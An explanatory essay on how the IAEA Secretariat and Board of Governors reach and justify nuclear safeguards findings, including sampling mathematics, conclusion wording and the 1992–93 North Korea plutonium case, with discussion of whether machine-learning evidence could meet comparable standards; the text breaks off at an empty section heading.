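# How the IAEA Justifies Its Safeguards Findings to the Board of Governors, and Whether Machine-Learning Evidence Can Meet the Same Tests

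## What a safeguards finding is and who makes it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. These checks are called safeguards. IAEA staff visit nuclear plants, measure uranium and plutonium, and compare the results with what each government has declared. They use that comparison and other information to make findings about individual states. Most findings are favourable and are accepted without argument. Occasionally, staff find that a state has broken its obligations. Such findings can go to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

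Governments contest adverse findings. The accused state wants to know what the evidence is and how to answer it, and the governments that must vote on the matter want reasons they can defend. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It can sort large volumes of camera footage, satellite images and documents, but often nobody can fully explain a particular output. Whether such an output could support a finding against a state depends on who makes findings and how much they have to show.

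### The agreements

The duty to accept safeguards comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons and agrees to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The agreements cover "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state, which in practice means uranium, plutonium and thorium. The state keeps accounts of this material, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. The IAEA applied some form of safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's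 *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

The word "all" includes material that a state has kept off its books, as the IAEA (2022) notes in its safeguards glossary. For two decades, inspectors concentrated on declared plants. After they uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the agency worked to improve its ability to find what states had not declared. One result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts an additional protocol gives the IAEA more information, for example about its uranium mines, and lets inspectors into more places. Where both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol are in force, the staff can reach what the agency calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This is the strongest finding in the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report.

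The protocol broadened what the IAEA can conclude about a country as well as where its inspectors can go. Inspectors can test whether anything has left a declared store by counting and weighing what is there, but no count can establish that a country has no undeclared nuclear work. That finding rests on a judgement that staff looked in the right places, with good enough methods, and found no sign of such work.

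### Who evaluates and who decides

The Secretariat, which consists of the Director General and the staff, gathers and evaluates the evidence. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides what to do about it. Under the agency's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, the Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, where all member states sit. The staff answer to the Board but may not take instructions from any individual government.

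The Statute's drafters seem to have pictured an inspector who discovers a breach and reports it. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, describes a much longer process. A team of inspectors and analysts reviews the information on each country. An inspector who notices an inconsistency first raises it on the spot with the plant operator or a state official. If that fails, the matter goes to a section head, then a division director, then the deputy director general who runs the Department of Safeguards, and finally the Director General. Staff grade what they find along the way. In the agency's 2001 glossary, which Findlay reproduces, a "discrepancy" is a mismatch in the records. It becomes an "anomaly" if it involves a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. Refusing an inspector access is also an anomaly.

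The Director General then tries to settle the matter with the government concerned, and usually reports to the Board only after that. People disagree about how far he should shape the report. Mohamed ElBaradei, who held the post from 1997 to 2009, moved the final drafting into his own office. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards, told Findlay that the resulting delays gave suspected states time to fix the problem. Another former official, Tariq Rauf, told Findlay that ElBaradei questioned the department's recommendations but never substantially altered a report. In both accounts, many people have worked on the text and argued over its adjectives before it reaches the Board.

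The Board is a political body. The General Conference elects 22 of its members for two-year terms, and the outgoing Board designates the others for one year from among the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Article VI.E of the IAEA Statute gives each member one vote and requires a simple majority of those "present and voting" for every question except the amount of the budget, which needs two thirds. The Board can add other questions to the two-thirds category by simple majority. A quorum is two thirds of the members, or 24 states, so when only a quorum is present, 13 votes can carry a finding of non-compliance even if all 24 states vote. No state has a veto. In practice the Board seeks consensus first. Findlay charted its votes on four non-compliance resolutions, from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011, and found that support declined.

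Governors see less than the staff do. They receive the Director General's written report, and safeguards experts usually brief them beforehand and take questions. But paragraph 5 of the IAEA model agreement protects confidential information, and the Secretariat may give the Board details about a state "only to the extent necessary for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". Outsiders often have to wait for the Board to lift a restriction, as it did when it released a report on Iran by the IAEA (2025) at its meeting of 20 November 2025. Some Board members also lack the means to test what they see. Findlay points out that small delegations, which vote like the rest, may have no technical adviser in Vienna or at home.

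### Two routes to the Security Council

The older route is Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. It runs as follows:

1. The inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General".
2. He "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board of Governors".
3. If there is "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred", the Board must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
4. The Board "shall report the non-compliance to all members", and also to the Security Council and the General Assembly of the United Nations.

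If the state still fails to correct the problem, the Board may cut off IAEA assistance and ask for equipment back, and the agency may suspend the state's membership rights. The drafters wrote the article with IAEA aid projects in mind, which is why it uses the term "recipient State". Governments and the Secretariat have since read it as covering safeguards agreements generally.

The newer route is paragraph 19 of the IAEA model agreement. The Board examines relevant information reported by the Director General. If it concludes that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material covered by the agreement to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, it may make the reports provided for in paragraph C of Article XII. Before doing so, it must take account of how much assurance the safeguards already applied provide, and give the State every reasonable opportunity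 to offer any necessary reassurance.

Paragraph 19 lets the Board act when the agency is unable to verify that no diversion took place, even if nobody can prove that one did. Suppose a government bars inspectors from a building, and nobody can show whether plutonium went into a weapon there. If the rule required proof of diversion, the state could prevent the Board from acting by keeping inspectors out.

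*IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022), a paper on what "diversion" and "non-compliance" mean, says the negotiators intended this. They doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion, and wanted the Board to have its powers "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance", as a review of the negotiations put it. That review calls for some caution because American participants compiled it for their own government, the official records remain closed, and the US government kept the review classified until 1996 (*INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, 1997). But participants and experts from other countries checked it before it was final, and the wording of paragraph 19 supports the same reading.

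The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible, so if any doubt counted as inability to verify, the Board could report every state in the world. Carlson sets the threshold at the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. On his account, the Board needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. The Board may not infer diversion merely because it does not know what some material was for. This standard is in tension with his other point, that paragraph 19 exists for cases where suspicion remains and proof is out of reach, because a refusal of access may leave the probabilities unclear. Carlson would treat the refusal itself as a serious breach, so the Board would not need to reach a view on diversion.

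A state that passes up its chance to reassure the Board therefore gives the Board a further reason to act. Carlson argues that a failure to declare material or activities creates a presumption that it might be part of a diversion scheme, and that the state must then explain it. He notes that the failure could also have innocent causes, including misunderstanding, poor training and weak regulators. Under paragraph 18 of the IAEA model agreement, the Board can also demand any step that it considers "essential and urgent" for verification, and the state must take it without delay, even if the two sides are in formal dispute.

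A state has comparatively few ways to contest a finding. It may ask the Board to consider any question about the interpretation or application of its agreement, and the Board must invite it to take part in the discussion. Most unsettled disputes can go to a tribunal of three arbitrators, but paragraph 22 excludes disputes over a finding under paragraph 19. The Board therefore both hears the state's answer and decides whether it is good enough. The Statute refers disputes about its own interpretation or application to the International Court of Justice, but that is a slow and indirect way to challenge a reading of the evidence.

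Lawyers also disagree about how the routes fit together, because the Board "shall" report under Article XII.C and "may" report under paragraph 19. The IAEA's legal office concluded in November 2003 that the choice lies with the Board. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, defends that view by arguing that the Statute binds a state only through its safeguards agreement; some states with agreements are not members of the agency. Findlay also records the reply that the Statute binds the Board whatever a state has signed. Carlson holds that "may" was meant to give the Board a power it might otherwise have lacked, and that the Board must report once it finds non-compliance. Goldschmidt (2009) observes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the Statute sets no deadline for reporting. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and decided to report it to the Security Council in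 February 2006.

### No definition and no standard of proof

The Statute uses the term "non-compliance" without defining it, and the term does not appear in the NPT or INFCIRC/153. The IAEA glossary defines it in one sentence as a "violation by a State of its obligations" under its safeguards agreement. The glossary has no legal status, and its definition leaves open whether submitting a form late counts. The 2001 edition also gave examples, such as obstructing inspectors.

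In June 2022 Carlson urged the agency to use the coming revision of its glossary to build a common understanding of "diversion" and "non-compliance". The new edition appeared that October with a wider description of diversion, close to the one he favoured, and a shorter entry on non-compliance.

Neither text sets a standard of proof, meaning how sure the Board must be before it states something as fact. The Board has never required proof beyond reasonable doubt, the test in many criminal courts, and has at times acted on grounds for suspicion. By 2022 it had found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It made a further finding against Iran in 2025. It declined to find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, although the Secretariat had reported failures by both.

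Findlay thinks the vagueness is worth keeping. Each case has been different, and he expects any careful definition to fail in marginal cases, where the evidence is suspicious but not conclusive. Discretion lets inspectors resolve small errors without a diplomatic crisis, and it gives a government that has made a mistake a reason to cooperate. It also lets the Secretariat keep to technical facts. Since 2003 the Director General has avoided the word "non-compliance" in his reports and left that judgement to the Board.

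Goldschmidt, who ran the Department of Safeguards before Heinonen, thinks the drawbacks are too great. He argues that the Board treated similar breaches differently for political reasons and that Iran then exploited the inconsistency. He proposes that every special report on a single state count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General explicitly states otherwise. He argues that the Secretariat would not respond by hiding awkward cases in its yearly report, because it could not risk being caught covering up a real programme. He also notes that a report need not lead to punishment. In 2004 the Board sent Libya's case to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council welcomed Libya's cooperation.

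Findlay replies that a Director General who wanted flexibility would state otherwise each time, and nothing would change. He is probably right, but he is defending discretion over outcomes, and much of Goldschmidt's complaint is about reasons. The Board could still treat two states differently and explain which facts made the difference. Without that explanation, the next accused state cannot tell what it has to disprove.

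### The evidence

The Secretariat draws on six main kinds of evidence:

- Material accounts give the amount of material unaccounted for in each accounting area, which is the opening stock plus additions, minus removals and the closing stock.
- Seals and cameras show whether anyone opened a container or moved an item between inspections.
- Samples of nuclear material, or of dust wiped from surfaces, let laboratories identify which elements and isotopes are or were present.
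- Commercial satellite images show building, demolition and traffic at sites that inspectors may be unable to enter.
- Open sources such as scientific papers, trade records and news reports sometimes mention work that a state has not declared.
- Other governments pass on information, including intelligence whose origin they may not want disclosed.

These differ greatly in how well an outsider can check them. Anyone with the figures can redo a material balance, and paragraph 30 of the IAEA model agreement requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the result. A gap smaller than the measurement error means little. Paragraph 19 sets no such requirement for the "relevant information" that the Director General puts before the Board, so an intelligence report or a reading of a photograph can reach the Board without a stated margin of error. Paragraph 6 directs the agency to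 take full account of technological developments in safeguards, which allows for new analytical tools.

### Explaining a result and repeating it

Explainability and reproducibility matter when a finding is based on a machine's output. Explainability is the degree to which people can learn and check why a model gave a particular output. Reproducibility is whether another competent party reaches the same result from the same inputs and method.

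Evidence can be reproducible or explainable without being both. An image classifier with fixed settings may return the same answer every time it is run on a photograph, even though nobody can say which features led to that answer. An inspector can explain why a room looked freshly cleared, but no one can repeat the observation once the owner has refurnished it. A reproducible result can also be wrong, since two laboratories that share a faulty method will agree with each other. Reproducing a result also requires access to the inputs, so if confidentiality rules keep them inside the Secretariat, only the Secretariat can repeat the work.

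How good an explanation has to be depends on who needs it. If software flags one frame of video from a pond where a reactor stores used fuel, the inspector only needs to know which frame it was and which part of it triggered the flag. He can then check the original footage against the seals and the operator's log, without relying on the software's result.

The accused state needs to know what the IAEA thinks happened, where and when, in enough detail to offer another explanation, such as that a crane was under repair. The state knows its own plant better than the IAEA does. But it may also gain the most from learning exactly what the software misses, so the Secretariat has a reason to withhold the details the state would need for a rebuttal.

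A Board member usually has no access to the footage or the plant, but she can use information about the method: how often the software raises false alarms on material of this kind, whether a person confirmed the frame, what innocent explanations the staff considered, and whether any other evidence supports the same conclusion. A diagram of which pixels influenced the model would help the inspector more than the Board member.

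## The yearly conclusion that nuclear material stayed in peaceful use

For most countries in most years, the Secretariat reports in its safeguards conclusion that it found nothing wrong. This amounts to a claim that something is absent, and the Secretariat must be able to justify it even when nobody objects.

### One state's file

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), known by its number GOV/2014/41, describes the procedure. One of its examples is a state with two declared plants: a uranium conversion facility, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another, and a research reactor. Work on such a state starts with the technical routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb. One route has four steps:

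1. The state removes declared uranium from the conversion plant.
2. It makes the uranium into targets at an undeclared workshop.
3. It irradiates the targets in the research reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium.
4. It separates the plutonium from the targets without declaring the work.

Staff call this acquisition path analysis. They set an objective for each step, such as detecting the removal of uranium or the misuse of the reactor, and choose inspections and other checks to meet it. The analysis covers what the country is technically able to do and excludes any judgement about its government's intentions. The staff write up the result as a "State-level safeguards approach" and schedule the work for each year.

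Most of the information in the file comes from the state and from the IAEA's own inspections. In 2014 the agency was receiving about 700,000 entries a year in accounting reports worldwide, along with some 2,100 declarations under additional protocols. Inspectors also collect camera footage, which software can filter before a person looks at it. Very little of the information comes from other governments, and the IAEA told the Board that some of it had proved accurate and some had lacked credibility.

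Specialists check each piece of information before anyone relies on it, largely by comparing it with other information. If one state reports sending uranium to another, the second state's accounts should show the delivery. Some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding, so staff compare a state's declared stock with the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centres. When a dust sample contains particles that do not fit the declared work, staff look for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination, and raise the matter with the state as appropriate.

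A State evaluation group then considers all the information together. The IAEA has such a group for every state with a safeguards agreement in force, led by a country officer and made up of staff who know the relevant kinds of nuclear plant. The group mainly checks whether the information is consistent. In the example, a satellite image might show a building near the reactor that is not on the site map the state submitted, or a scientific paper might describe research with uranium that is missing from the state's inventory. The staff would ask the state for an explanation and, if necessary, a corrected map or inventory, and might also ask to visit.

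These exchanges are the state's main chance to affect the result before anyone reaches a conclusion. The state can usually answer from its own records. When a question arises from another government's information, the staff still approach the state first, but GOV/2014/41 contains no commitment to show it that information. The state might therefore have to answer a question without knowing what prompted it.

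The group records its analysis and recommended findings in a State evaluation report. The division that handles the country reviews the report, and the division's director must clear it. A committee for the whole Department of Safeguards and its subcommittee then examine it, and a separate section checks its quality. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General. With so many reviewers, somebody is likely to notice a careless mistake. But all the reviewers before the Director General work in the same department, including the quality section, which belongs to the office of the department's head. Auditors from outside the department periodically examine its processes rather than re-evaluating countries.

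### What reaches the Board

The Director General reports the conclusions for all states in the Safeguards Implementation Report, along with the agency's own performance and any difficulties. The Board considered the report for 2025 at its meeting of 8 to 12 June 2026.

In the procedure that the IAEA describes, the State evaluation report goes only to the internal committee and the Director General, not to the Board. The safeguards approach and the yearly schedule are also internal, although staff discuss the relevant parts of the approach with the state concerned. Within the Department of Safeguards, people may see a file only if their duties require it. Governors therefore learn what the Secretariat concluded about a country and what kind of agreement the conclusion falls under. They cannot repeat the comparison of accounts, samples and images that led to the conclusion, because they do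 not see it.

The Board "takes note" of the report rather than approving its conclusions. Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, describes this as a neutral acknowledgement that the Board has received the information. The Board then authorises the publication of the Safeguards Statement (which contains the findings and conclusions), a background note and a summary. In June 2026, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, asked for their release in *Agenda item 5(c)* and thanked the agency for information on how the Department of Safeguards uses artificial intelligence.

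A state receives more information about its own safeguards results than other governments do. Its safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to send it statements on the verification work in its territory and the conclusions inspectors drew from that work. The state can raise questions about these statements.

### The wording of the conclusions

The wording depends on which agreements are in force. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, a page on the agency's website, gives these versions:

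| Agreements in force | What staff looked for and found no sign of | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement and additional protocol, all evaluations complete | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared sites; undeclared material or activities | "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" (the broader conclusion) |
| The same two agreements, evaluation of undeclared work still under way | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared sites | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
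| Comprehensive safeguards agreement only | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared sites | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
| Item-specific agreement, which covers only listed plants, materials or equipment | Diversion or misuse of the listed items | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer agreement, under which a nuclear-weapon state offers some of its plants for inspection | Undeclared withdrawal of material from safeguards | Material under safeguards in the selected plants remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
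| No safeguards agreement | Not applicable | No conclusion |

Each favourable conclusion infers where the material was from what the staff did not find. That inference is reasonable if the staff looked hard enough. The IAEA therefore requires a "sufficient level" of safeguards activities, a full evaluation of the available information, and follow-up on every anomaly, question and inconsistency. It also requires that no indication remain that "in its judgement" would constitute a safeguards concern. That condition allows staff to find something odd, investigate it and decide that it does not matter, in which case the published conclusion would read the same as if they had found nothing odd.

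The broader conclusion covers "all" nuclear material in a country, while the next one down covers only "declared" material. The Secretariat can draw it only after it has finished evaluating whether the country has undeclared material or activities, and must reconfirm it every year. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Secretariat drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force. The IAEA also reported 75 broader conclusions for 2024, including the first for Morocco.

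The Secretariat has not yet satisfied itself that the 63 states have no undeclared work, but the continuing evaluation alone does not mean they are under suspicion. The published wording is the same whether staff have barely started evaluating a country or have a specific worry about it, so a Board member would have to look elsewhere in the report or ask to find out which is the case.

A state can also lose the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong, because the conclusion depends on what inspectors are able to check as well as on how the state behaves. Ukraine had it in 2014. For 2025, as the European Union noted, the Secretariat was again unable to draw it because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of the material that Ukraine had declared. The Secretariat found no indication of a proliferation concern and drew a narrower conclusion. For the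 same year, it drew no conclusion at all on material that Iran had earlier declared at several plants.

### States for which there is no conclusion

Some states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement receive no conclusion because of a small quantities protocol, an addition to the agreement meant to reduce paperwork for countries with little or no nuclear material. The original version of the protocol suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures. A state that has it need not send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA has no right to carry out verification there.

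The Secretariat therefore has no full list of the material and no right to check it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that these limits significantly affect the agency's ability to draw a credible conclusion. In 2005 the Board adopted a revised protocol that requires the initial report and allows inspections. A state that has a nuclear facility or plans to build one is not eligible for it. By 30 June 2025, 86 states had the revised version in operation and 13 still had the original.

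The original protocol always had these limits, yet the IAEA used to draw conclusions for these states. In 2014, when 42 states still had the original text, it told the Board that it would continue to draw a conclusion for every state each year. The IAEA now gives the time since 2005 as one reason for stopping, but time alone does not make an unchecked inventory harder to check. The difference is that the Secretariat now accepts less missing information, and for these states at least it has explained publicly why it can no longer reach a finding.

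### The part that can be calculated

Inspectors rarely need to measure every item in a store. They can pick some at random and work out beforehand how likely they are to catch a theft of a given size. Suppose that a state has taken material out of several containers and left them in place as though they were full. The usual approximation for the number of containers to check is:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

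Here inspectors check n of the N items in the store, and d of the N items are falsified. The chance that the inspectors miss all the falsified items is β (beta), so the chance of detection, meaning that they find at least one, is 1 − β.

If inspectors check n items out of N, the sample misses any particular falsified item with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that it misses all d falsified items is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. It is approximate because the draws are not quite independent. Once the sample has missed one falsified item, fewer unchecked places remain for the others.

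If a store holds 100 items, 5 of them falsified, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detection, then N = 100, d = 5 and β = 0.1. The fifth root of 0.1 is about 0.631, and 100 × (1 − 0.631) is 36.9, so inspectors must check 37 items. An exact count of the possible samples also gives 37, because checking 37 items gives a 90.7% chance of detection and checking 36 gives just under 90%.

The number d depends on how much missing material the inspectors want to be sure of detecting. If each container holds a fifth of a significant quantity, a state would have to empty five to obtain the whole amount, so d = 5. If a single container holds all of it, d = 1 and inspectors must check 90 of the 100 to have the same chance of detection. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a large theft spread over many small items than the loss of one valuable item.

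The IAEA has set such probabilities in its Safeguards Criteria, a set of rules from the 1980s for inspecting declared plants. The IAEA lists three levels: 90%, 50% and 20%. The choice depends on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. In the store of 100 items with 5 falsified, the two lower levels would require checks on 13 and 5 items. The Criteria also say how quickly inspectors should be able to detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity:

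- one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor;
- three months for such material in used reactor fuel;
- one year for natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing before anyone could use it in a bomb.

Anyone who knows N, d and β can check the sample size with a pocket calculator, and a state that thought the sample too small or too large could say which number was wrong. But the calculation relies on three assumptions. Inspectors must choose the items at random, so the operator cannot predict which ones they will open. Their instruments must recognise a falsified item, which is easier if a container is empty than if a little of its contents is missing. And the store's list must be complete, because inspectors cannot draw an item that is not on it.

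The chance that nothing is missing after a clean inspection depends on how common falsification is as well as on the chance of detection, so a 90% chance of detection does not imply a 90% chance that nothing is missing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stores contain five falsified items each. Inspections with a 90% chance of detection would miss about 10 of the 100, so only about one clean result in a thousand would be wrong. If 5,000 of the stores contained five falsified items each, the same inspections would miss about 500, and one clean result in eleven would be wrong. To say how likely it is that a particular state diverted nothing, the Secretariat would need to estimate how likely the state was to cheat in the first place. It excludes judgements of intention from its path analysis, so its detection probabilities measure only how good the inspection is.

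### The part that rests on judgement

For declared plants, the IAEA expresses its goals as a probability of detection within a set time. No comparable probability is available for the finding that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA told the Board in 2014 that the safeguards approach would specify the level of work for these only "in more general terms", with details in each year's schedule.

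The sampling formula cannot fill this gap because it relies on a list, such as the items in a store, and nobody has a list of all the buildings in a country where secret work might be going on. Nobody knows how many signs such work would leave either, or how likely an analyst would be to recognise them in a photograph or a scientific paper. The agency cannot learn its miss rate from experience, because it does not know how many secret plants it has missed.

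Some governments objected that proving a negative is impossible. Rockwood replies that the IAEA can look for indications of secret work, and that failing to find any can justify confidence. Her example is Iraq in 2003, when inspectors found no sign that the country had resumed its nuclear weapons programme and turned out to be right. She also rejects the argument that the agency may follow up indications it receives but may not search for them.

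Her reply holds up if the search was likely to find any secret work that existed. The IAEA had no findings of secret work in Iraq before 1991 either, but it was concentrating on declared plants, so the lack of findings was very weak evidence. By 2003 the Security Council had given inspectors much wider powers. Most broader conclusions fall between these two cases. A Board member can tell that an additional protocol makes the search better, but not by how much, or whether the search was good enough in a particular country.

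The Secretariat has since made its search planning more systematic. Between 2019 and 2023 it revised the method for states that already have the broader conclusion. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing enough material for one bomb. Staff can use these times to estimate how long a given country would need to complete each route. They class a route as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if two to five, and long term if more than five. They give more attention to short routes and to those that use the most sensitive materials. Each route has a "coverage goal", and each step, including those that would take place in secret, has a "performance target".

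The IAEA's public account gives no figures for its coverage goals or performance targets, so they do not supply the missing probabilities. The agency reports that its revised method produced "consistent, well documented, and reproducible results" for the 45 states to which it had applied the method by mid-2025, but those results are plans for safeguards work. If this claim is correct, staff who follow the same instructions will plan similar searches for similar states. It does not establish that two groups with the same file would agree on whether a strange building or an ambiguous paper was innocent, and the agency reports no trial in which two groups independently evaluated the same state.

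The judgement about undeclared work also affects the inspections whose detection probabilities can be calculated. Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can inspect some of that state's declared plants less often. In Rockwood's example, the agency can cut inspections at a power reactor from four a year to one if it has assurance that the country has no secret plant for extracting plutonium. This is sensible because used fuel is of little use for a bomb until someone extracts the plutonium. But if the assurance is wrong, inspectors will be visiting less often in the country where a diversion would matter most. In 2014 the IAEA reported that 53 states under such arrangements held 75% of all nuclear material under safeguards and accounted for about half of the safeguards budget.

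### What governments asked in 2013 and 2014

The Secretariat wrote GOV/2014/41 because governments had asked how it reached its judgements. Their questions concerned the "State-level concept", its name for planning and evaluating safeguards for a country as a whole instead of plant by plant. Russia challenged it in 2012, and other states shared some of its concerns. As Rockwood recounts, critics feared that the agency would make political and subjective judgements about states. They also wanted definitions of terms such as "safeguards-relevant information".

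The Director General responded in August 2013 with an 11-page report, GOV/2013/38. The Board took note of it, but many members wanted more detail. The Secretariat sorted their questions into eight subjects and invited written comments. It received 18 replies and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. During the meetings, governments added two subjects: how the agency protects information and how it draws its conclusions.

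On subjectivity, the IAEA replied with a closed list of six "State-specific factors" that staff may use when planning and evaluating work in a country:

- the type of agreement in force and the conclusion that the Secretariat has drawn;
- the country's nuclear plants and technical abilities;
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that keeps the nuclear accounts;
- whether certain measures, such as remote monitoring, are practical there;
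- how well the state and the agency cooperate;
- the agency's experience of working in the country.

Cooperation is the factor most open to political use, and the IAEA tied it to things staff can record, such as late reports, access for inspectors, visas and replies to questions. A state can therefore dispute specific facts, for example by showing that a report arrived on time. But the IAEA did not publish how much weight each factor carries, so the state would find it harder to tell whether the correction should change anything.

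The IAEA's answer on information was weaker. It defined safeguards-relevant information as information that is relevant to safeguards and contributes to soundly based conclusions, which nearly repeats the term. The accompanying list of sources is more useful, as is the assurance that staff validate every item and act on none without thorough analysis. The agency said it limits personal bias through group work, structured methods, training and layers of internal review.

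On the subject that governments had added, GOV/2014/41 described the steps from the evaluation group to the Board and gave the wording for each type of agreement. It set no threshold for when an indication becomes a safeguards concern and did not work through a past evaluation, even with the country's name removed. Confidentiality would have made such an example difficult, since readers might recognise a country from its plants. The Secretariat could still have invented an example, as it did for the conversion plant and the research reactor, and continued it past the planning stage to show which explanations from the state would have satisfied the evaluation group.

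## North Korea, 1992 to 1993: measurements that others could recalculate

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not come into force until 10 April 1992. By then the country had been running a small reactor at Yongbyon for six years without inspection. On 4 May 1992 it gave the IAEA its initial report, a list of all its nuclear material. Less than eleven months later the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. The case began with laboratory measurements, which another laboratory could repeat if it had the samples. Satellite images came later and were harder to check.

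### What North Korea declared and what inspectors sampled

North Korea declared a single run, or campaign, of reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. It said it did this in 1990 with damaged fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the declared amount of plutonium at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. The work took place in an unfinished, 180-metre-long plant that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Officials also told Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, that scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium from research reactor fuel in the 1970s.

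Inspectors took samples of the finished plutonium and of the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium. The plant's operators were willing to help but had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste. North Korean officials said some of the operators received excessive doses of radiation.

The IAEA had only recently gained access to the technique for analysing such wipes, through its work in Iraq. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations filmed by the US national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA official Demetrius Perricos recalled that the North Koreans agreed to the wipes because they did not know what the agency could learn from them. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples. By July 1992 the results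 were diverging from North Korea's declaration.

### Plutonium and waste that did not match

Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Uranium first becomes plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, some of which then becomes plutonium-241. The share of plutonium-240 therefore indicates how heavily the reactor irradiated the fuel. Reprocessing leaves that share practically unchanged, because an element's isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. If all the material came from one batch of fuel, the finished plutonium and the traces left in the waste and the equipment should have had the same mixture.

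Albright reports that the fraction of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the fraction in the finished plutonium. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea had stated. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves from different pairs. There should therefore be other waste somewhere that matched the declared plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the declared waste.

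North Korea replied that waste from the 1970s had mixed with the newer waste. Mixing could change the isotopes in a waste tank without affecting the finished product, but it would not explain the glove-box measurements. North Korea also said that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation, because the arrangement of the control rods had slowed the reaction on one side of the reactor. This is plausible in general, since fuel at the centre of such a reactor receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge. Operating records could have settled the question, but North Korea supplied few. Some US and IAEA officials told Albright that North Korea's account of the reactor might explain a few inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements.

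### Dating the separation

The glove-box samples also contained americium-241, which forms when plutonium-241 decays. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 therefore shows how long ago someone last purified the plutonium.

Suppose that freshly purified plutonium contains P₀ atoms of plutonium-241 and no americium. Let λP and λA be the decay constants of plutonium-241 and americium-241, meaning the fraction of the atoms that decays per unit of time. After a time t, the numbers of plutonium-241 atoms (P) and americium-241 atoms (A) are:

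P = P₀ e^(−λP t)

A = P₀ × λP/(λP − λA) × (e^(−λA t) − e^(−λP t))

The formula for A counts the americium that has formed and subtracts the little that has already decayed. Dividing A by P gives the ratio R, and solving for t gives the age:

t = ln(1 + R(λP − λA)/λP)/(λP − λA)

A decay constant is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the half-life. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years, so λP is about 0.0485 per year. Americium-241 has a half-life of about 433 years, so λA is about 0.0016. If a sample holds 10 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241, R is 0.10. The expression inside the logarithm is then 1.0967, its logarithm is 0.0923, and dividing that by 0.0469 gives 1.97 years.

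The same formula gives an R of about 0.05 after one year and 0.16 after three. Samples from mid-1992 with ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16 would indicate purification in 1991, 1990 and 1989. The IAEA's analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in those three years.

The starting quantity P₀ cancels out of the ratio A/P, so a speck of dust is enough to date a campaign. For the same reason, the date does not indicate how much plutonium the campaign produced.

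### What the state could dispute

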